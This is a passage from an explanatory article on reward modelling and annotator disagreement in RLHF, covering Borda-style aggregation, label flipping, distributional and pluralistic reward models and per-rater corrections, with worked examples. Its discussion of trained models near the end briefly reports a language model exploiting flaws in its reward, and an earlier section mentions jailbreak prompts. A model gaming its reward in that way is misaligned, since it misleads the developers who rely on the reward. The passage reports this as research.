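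At the minimum of the loss, each response's total predicted wins against all other responses equal its total actual wins. Predicted wins rise with the score, so a response with more actual wins must have a higher score. The proof assumes unlimited data, comparisons between random pairs, and a model that can give any response any score.

Suppose 100 people compare three wedding toasts, one of which contains a joke about a saint. Eighty like the joke, but the other 20, who are devout, find it deeply offensive.

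| Toast | Value to each of the 80 | Value to each of the 20 | Average value | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the joke | 3 | −20 | −1.6 | 80% |
| Plain | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 60% |
| Dull | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 10% |

The joke gets the highest reward even though its average value is the lowest. This would be true even if the offence were a hundred times worse, because a comparison records which toast a person prefers but not by how much. Siththaranjan and colleagues use their own example of a chatbot that advises on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather read about something other than grants for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention the grants less often.

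The scores also mispredict how many people prefer one option to another. In the toast example, the best-fitting scores predict that 93% of people prefer the joke to the dull toast and 67% prefer it to the plain one, but the true figure is 80% in both cases. The predictions are wrong because no single scale can fit two groups that rank the toasts differently.

The response with the highest Borda count isn't always the one the majority prefers, though. Suppose 60 people rank three responses A, B, C and the other 40 rank them B, C, A. A beats each rival with 60% of the votes, but B has a higher Borda count (70%) because everyone prefers it to C. Many people would welcome B as a compromise, but A would have won if the developer had left out C, so the ranking depends on which responses the developer chose to compare.

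The rule also gives annotators a reason to lie. If the 60 people claimed to prefer C to B, B's Borda count would fall to 40% and A would win. An and Du (2026) note in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that preference learning applies voting rules like this one even when developers don't intend to take a position on how to combine people's preferences.

### Correcting doubtful pairs

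Annotators often disagree about which of two responses is better. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites agreement of about 63% on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data. Random answers would agree half of the time because the order of the responses is arbitrary, so kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is about 0.26. Annotators would agree this often if every pair had a right answer and each annotator independently chose it about three quarters of the time. Under those assumptions, even a perfect reward model would match only about three quarters of their labels.

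*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) attributes part of the problem to wrong and ambiguous labels. It studies reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way of training a language model on a reward model's scores. It also notes that in most pairs, one response is only slightly preferable to the other. A developer who suspects a label is wrong can flip it, soften it or drop the pair. The table shows how each choice affects 100 similar pairs, each labeled by a different annotator, when 60 annotators prefer the concise response and 40 prefer the detailed one.

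| Treatment | Average target for the concise response | Best score gap |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all labels | 60% | 0.41 |
| Soften all labels to 90% certainty | 58% | 0.32 |
| Flip the 40 minority labels | 100% | No limit |
| Drop the 40 minority pairs | 100% | No limit |

If the 40 labels were mistakes, flipping or dropping them would be right. If 40% of people like detail, dropping the pairs erases a real difference of opinion as completely as flipping them does. With one label per pair, the developer can't tell which is the case.

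*Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) gives some support for dropping pairs. On about 17,000 HH-RLHF dialogues, a reward model trained only on pairs classified as "robust" led to better RLHF results than one trained on all the pairs. This suggests some of the excluded labels were harmful, but they weren't necessarily mistakes, since the robust pairs may just be the ones people agree about.

### Why people prefer different responses

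In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) obtained the individual votes behind two datasets that had been released with only combined labels. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 with three to five. Zhang and colleagues count a pair as split if annotators preferred different responses, unless every preference was slight. By this definition, 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs were split.

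They then examined samples of split pairs and identified ten sources of disagreement. A pair can have more than one.

| Source of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| The request has several interpretations | 20% | 22% |
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
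| What the model is capable of | 4% | 4% |
| Whether to comply or refuse | 5% | 4% |
| Which kind of refusal is better | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in the responses | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most of the disagreement comes from individual preferences rather than annotation errors. The percentages are rough, because the researchers agreed only moderately on the causes (kappa of 0.58 to 0.59). Much of the disagreement also has little to do with moral values, so a reward model that represented all of it faithfully would mainly capture differences in how long people think an answer should be.

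The next experiment tested whether ordinary reward models treat pairs that split annotators differently. The table shows the average probability that a Bradley-Terry model gave to the response it scored higher.

| Test pairs | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all annotations | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all annotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators agreed on a winner | 0.786 | 0.669 | 0.751 | 0.718 |
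| Annotators agreed on a tie | 0.663 | 0.580 | 0.673 | 0.631 |
| Annotators split | 0.798 | 0.663 | 0.722 | 0.678 |

Training on all the annotations made the models less confident both on pairs where annotators split and on pairs where they agreed. A small gap between the two responses' rewards predicted disagreement slightly worse than guessing. The AUC, here the chance that a split pair has a smaller gap than an agreed one, was between 0.44 and 0.49, and guessing would give 0.5.

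In principle, training on all annotations should give an evenly split pair a gap of zero, so these models apparently failed to learn which pairs divide people. This is harder to learn and to test when each pair has few votes. If 70% of people prefer one response, four annotators will all choose the same one about 25% of the time, so some of the pairs counted as agreed would split if more people voted.

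### Predicting a spread of scores

One remedy is to predict a mean and a variance for each response instead of a single score. Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed this for HH-RLHF, where some annotators chose the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. The variance showed where the two aims conflicted. Penalising responses with high variance also made the model much less likely to favour answers to "jailbreaks", prompts meant to bypass a chatbot's safety training.

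Zhang and colleagues' version also learns from ties and from whether a preference was slight or significant. It was as accurate as the ordinary models, and its AUC for finding split pairs was 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.582 on HelpSteer2. The text of the responses therefore contains some information about disagreement that the ordinary models missed, but even an AUC of 0.615 is weak.

Fang and colleagues identify a problem with learning the spread from choices alone. If each response's value to people follows a normal distribution with mean *r* and standard deviation *s*, then

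P(A over B) = Φ((*r*ₐ − *r*ᵦ) / √(*s*ₐ² + *s*ᵦ²))

where Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. Doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so comparisons can't determine how large the spread is.

Their solution is to add two judgements of each response on its own, called anchors, such as whether it is acceptable and whether it is good. Let τ₁ and τ₂ be the values at which a response becomes acceptable and good, and let *z*₁ and *z*₂ be the shares of people who consider it so, converted by the inverse of Φ. Then

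*s* = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (*z*₁ − *z*₂) and *r* = τ₁ + *s* × *z*₁

For example, if τ₁ is 0 and τ₂ is 1, a response that 84% of people find acceptable and 50% find good has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. If only 69% find it acceptable and 50% still find it good, the mean stays at 1 but the standard deviation is 2.

Comparisons miss the offence in the toast example, but anchors from people could record it. Fang and colleagues instead took their anchors from an existing reward model or from language models acting as judges. The table shows results for a small Llama model trained on MultiPref and tested on the RewardBench benchmark and on PPE-P, the preference portion of another benchmark. A lower Brier score is better.

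| Training data | RewardBench accuracy | RewardBench Brier score | PPE-P accuracy | PPE-P Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 75.9% | 0.194 | 57.1% | 0.295 |
| Vote shares | 71.7% | 0.209 | 59.3% | 0.236 |
| Vote shares and anchors from DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 80.4% | 0.167 | 58.2% | 0.239 |

Vote shares did better than majority labels on PPE-P and worse on RewardBench. Anchors helped a lot on RewardBench but not on PPE-P. When the training data came from a larger dataset, HelpSteer3, they improved results on both. Some of the gain probably comes from the extra information in another model's judgements. Giving the same judgements to an ordinary reward model could test this.

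A normal distribution also has only one peak, so it can't represent the two peaks in the ratings of the toast with the joke. Wang and colleagues' diffusion reward model can represent several. A language model converts the prompt and response into a list of numbers. A small network then uses those numbers to turn random noise into a set of ratings in ten steps. Repeating this 32 times produces 32 possible ratings, which may cluster around different values.

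The model averaged 66.2 on reward-model benchmarks. ArmoRM, a conventional model that Wang and colleagues describe as having the same training data and underlying language model, averaged 62.3. Wang and colleagues also compared the model's ratings with people's ratings in HelpSteer2. For helpfulness, the model's Wasserstein distance from the human ratings was 0.80, compared with 1.03 for a baseline that predicted the same overall distribution for every response. For correctness, the model did better than the baseline on this measure but slightly worse on two others.

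The model produced separate clusters for 63% of the responses that some people rated low for helpfulness and others rated high. But it also did so for 38% of those whose ratings differed by at most one point, so separate clusters are far from proof that people disagree.

### Several reward models, or one correction per rater

Predicting a separate spread of scores for each response doesn't show whether the same people like both. Suppose a second toast has a slightly worse joke about the same saint. Everyone prefers the first joke, including people offended by both. But if the model draws the two scores independently, it will sometimes combine an offended person's view of the first joke with an amused person's view of the second. With an 80-20 split, it would predict that 16% of people prefer the worse joke.

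A set of complete reward models avoids this problem. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) gives each model in the set a weight, which counts toward the response that model scores higher. The set is calibrated if each response's share of the total weight matches the share of annotators who prefer it. Two models with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 would reproduce every split in the toast example exactly.

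Finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable in general, so Halpern and colleagues build an approximate one step by step:

1. Train a reward model on the share of annotators who preferred each response.
2. For each pair, subtract the set's current share of votes from the annotators' share.
3. Train another reward model on these differences, add it to the set, and recalculate all the weights.
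4. Repeat until the error stops falling.

If 70% of annotators prefer A and the first model votes for A, the difference is 0.7 − 1 = −0.3, which pushes the next model towards B. The method doesn't require knowing who the annotators were. But many different mixtures of people could produce the same vote shares, so the individual models don't necessarily correspond to real groups.

On four datasets, sets of two to four models had a lower squared error on new prompts than the best possible single model that always predicts the majority's favourite. That baseline is easy to beat because it ignores how closely annotators are split. When they split 60-40 on a pair, it has a squared error of 0.16, while an ordinary Bradley-Terry model with a reward gap of 0.41 has none, because it predicts a probability. The comparison therefore doesn't show that several models match annotators better than one trained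 on soft labels. The stronger argument for using several models is that each ranks responses consistently, so a developer can use each one to train a separate chatbot.

When the developer knows who gave each rating, a correction for each rater is cheaper. *PEBS* (2026) starts with one reward model trained on everyone's preferences in the PRISM conversations. It then fits a line for each rater *j*:

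predicted rating = α*ⱼ* × reward + β*ⱼ*

The slope α*ⱼ* measures how strongly the rater's scores respond to quality, and the offset β*ⱼ* is the rating they give a response with a reward of zero. The method pulls each rater's slope and offset towards the average, more strongly when the estimates are less certain.

Suppose Ana's slope is 20 and her offset is 50, while Ben's are 5 and 80. For rewards of 1 and 2, the predicted ratings are 70 and 90 for Ana and 85 and 90 for Ben. The correction accounts for Ben being more generous, but both still prefer the second response. *PEBS* proves that the correction never changes the ranking of responses when the slopes are positive, so it can't change how often the model picks the preferred response. It can improve predicted ratings, but it can't represent the devout guests, who rank the toasts differently from everyone else. MC-STL can represent them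 because it scores responses separately for each cluster of annotators.

### Uneven attributes

Either response in a comparison can be listed first, so neither label is rare, but there can be few pairs in which a particular value decides the preference. None of the split HelpSteer2 pairs that Zhang and colleagues examined involved safety, compared with 16% in MultiPref. A reward model trained on HelpSteer2 may therefore have few examples from which to learn how to weigh safety against helpfulness.

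In some datasets, people also rate each attribute separately. In HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues found that annotators' ratings differed by at least two points, on a scale from 0 to 4, for 43% of responses on helpfulness and 42% on correctness. These figures are close, although Wang and colleagues describe disagreement as more pronounced on subjective attributes. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people disagree about correctness partly because errors can be hard to notice.

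In MultiPref, annotators took opposite sides on helpfulness in 43% of pairs but gave identical answers on harmlessness in 87%. They may still disagree about harm, because many of the identical answers could be ties on pairs that contained nothing harmful. If 85% of all pairs were such ties, annotators would have agreed on only 13% of the remaining pairs, where harm was an issue.

High agreement on harmlessness doesn't guarantee high accuracy. On the RMB benchmark, the diffusion model picked the better response in 81% of helpfulness pairs and 74% of harmlessness pairs. The comparison involves different data, so it can't show whether the lower score comes from a lack of harmful examples.

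Skewed ratings can also cause errors when a developer adds the attribute scores together. Suppose most responses have a safety rating of 4 and a few have 0. If half the responses in a suspicious group are unsafe and the model can't tell which, it will predict 2 for each of them. An unsafe response with a helpfulness rating of 4 then gets a total of 6, the same as a clearly safe response with a helpfulness rating of 2. The developer could give safety more weight or require a minimum safety score. Either change has much the same effect as lowering a classifier's threshold for a rare label.

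### Effects on the trained model

Even a reward model that accurately represents a split among annotators can produce a language model that ignores the minority. During RLHF, developers usually penalise the language model for moving away from its original behaviour. If β is the strength of the penalty, and the gap is response A's reward minus response B's, optimal training multiplies the original odds of giving A instead of B by e^(gap/β).

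Suppose the original model gives A and B equally often and 60% of people prefer A, so the reward model scores A 0.41 higher than B. The trained model then gives A 60% of the time with β at 1 and 98% of the time with β at 0.1. If the developer instead generates both responses and picks the one with the higher score, the result is always A.

The training labels can still matter. Fang and colleagues used their reward models to train a small language model, then scored its answers with a larger reward model. With reward models trained on majority labels, answer quality quickly fell because the language model exploited flaws in the reward, but it remained stable with the reward model trained with anchors. The plain reward models trained on majority labels and on vote shares had done about equally well at picking the best of several answers, so that simpler test didn't reveal the problem. The larger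 reward model also gives each answer a single score, so it can't measure whether the answers served people with different preferences.

Wang and colleagues also report that RLHF with their diffusion reward model raised a chatbot's MT-Bench score from 59.4 to 74.8, compared with 73.6 for the best conventional reward model they tested. They describe using the average of the sampled ratings as the reward, so this small advantage isn't evidence that the spread of those ratings helped.

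*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of how to handle disagreement. In the study, 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rated 1,761 responses to prompts about gender. Each person rated five responses on five attributes, including toxicity and emotional awareness. People gave different ratings to the same response in 85% of cases.

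Ali and colleagues then trained seven language models of 1 to 14 billion parameters with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from preferences without a separate reward model. They compared five ways of handling disagreement about toxicity: keeping every rating, taking the majority rating, keeping only unanimous cases, using the first annotator's rating, and averaging the ratings. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than taking the majority rating did. A five-point scale reduced toxicity about 22% more than a yes-or-no scale did.

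The 53% is a relative difference. If majority voting reduced toxicity by 10 points, keeping every rating would reduce it by about 15. Preserving disagreement may not explain the whole difference, because the dataset with every rating was also larger. It had 5,475 ratings, about three for each response, while majority voting left at most one. It would be fairer to compare majority voting with keeping only the first person's rating, because both leave at most one rating per response, but only keeping the first rating preserves minority views in proportion. The yes-or-no scale also had less data, because Ali and colleagues removed the neutral ratings.

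The choice of raters also affected the models. On emotional awareness, models trained on liberal participants' ratings improved by 5.0 percentage points more than those trained on conservative participants' ratings, and models trained on white participants' ratings improved by 4.7 points more than those trained on Black participants' ratings. On toxicity, models trained on female participants' ratings improved by 3.4 points more than those trained on male participants' ratings. These differences don't show that one group has better judgement, because the groups disagree about what counts as toxic or emotionally aware.

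Chatbot evaluations can hide the benefits of respecting disagreement. Zhang and colleagues found that a language model judge picked a winner in 74% of the MultiPref pairs on which annotators disagreed, about as often as in pairs on which they agreed (73%). Of the 50 most divisive prompts they identified in another benchmark, 21 involved a choice between complying and refusing, and in all 21 the judge chose the response that complied. A chatbot that refuses whenever some users would want it to would score badly on such a test.

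### When several answers are acceptable

Asking people which response they prefer can create a conflict where none existed. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) give the example of asking when Malaysia became independent. Malaya became independent in 1957, and Malaysia was formed in 1963 when Malaya joined Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore. Both dates can be acceptable answers, but a comparison forces a choice between them. Chua and colleagues argue that choosing a single winner is a loss because the training target then treats an acceptable answer the same way as a bad one.

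In one study, 20 Malaysians judged three responses to each of 107 prompts, with three people per prompt. They could accept as many responses as they liked. For 79% of the prompts, at least two of the three people accepted more than one response, so for most of the judges, picking a single winner would discard a response they had accepted.

That figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because participants accepted 65% of all responses. If they had done so at random, about 80% of prompts would still have had more than one response with majority support. The participants' written reasons are better evidence that the discarded answers had merit. For example, they accepted one response to a question about language at work because it explained the tension between national identity and the norms of private companies.

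The study didn't train a reward model, and an ordinary reward model wouldn't necessarily discard the second answer. If people like two answers equally, the reward model will give them about the same score, and a language model trained with a penalty for moving away from its original behaviour can keep giving both. The second answer is lost when the developer always selects the highest-scoring answer or makes the penalty very weak.

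Halpern and colleagues suggest three ways to use a set of chatbots trained on different rewards. The developer can show users several answers or combine them into one, let each user choose a chatbot, or pick one at random according to the chatbots' weights. For the question about Malaysia, combining the answers is best because a single reply can explain both dates. For the wedding toast, random selection would still offend the devout guests most of the time, so the couple would be better off choosing a chatbot themselves.
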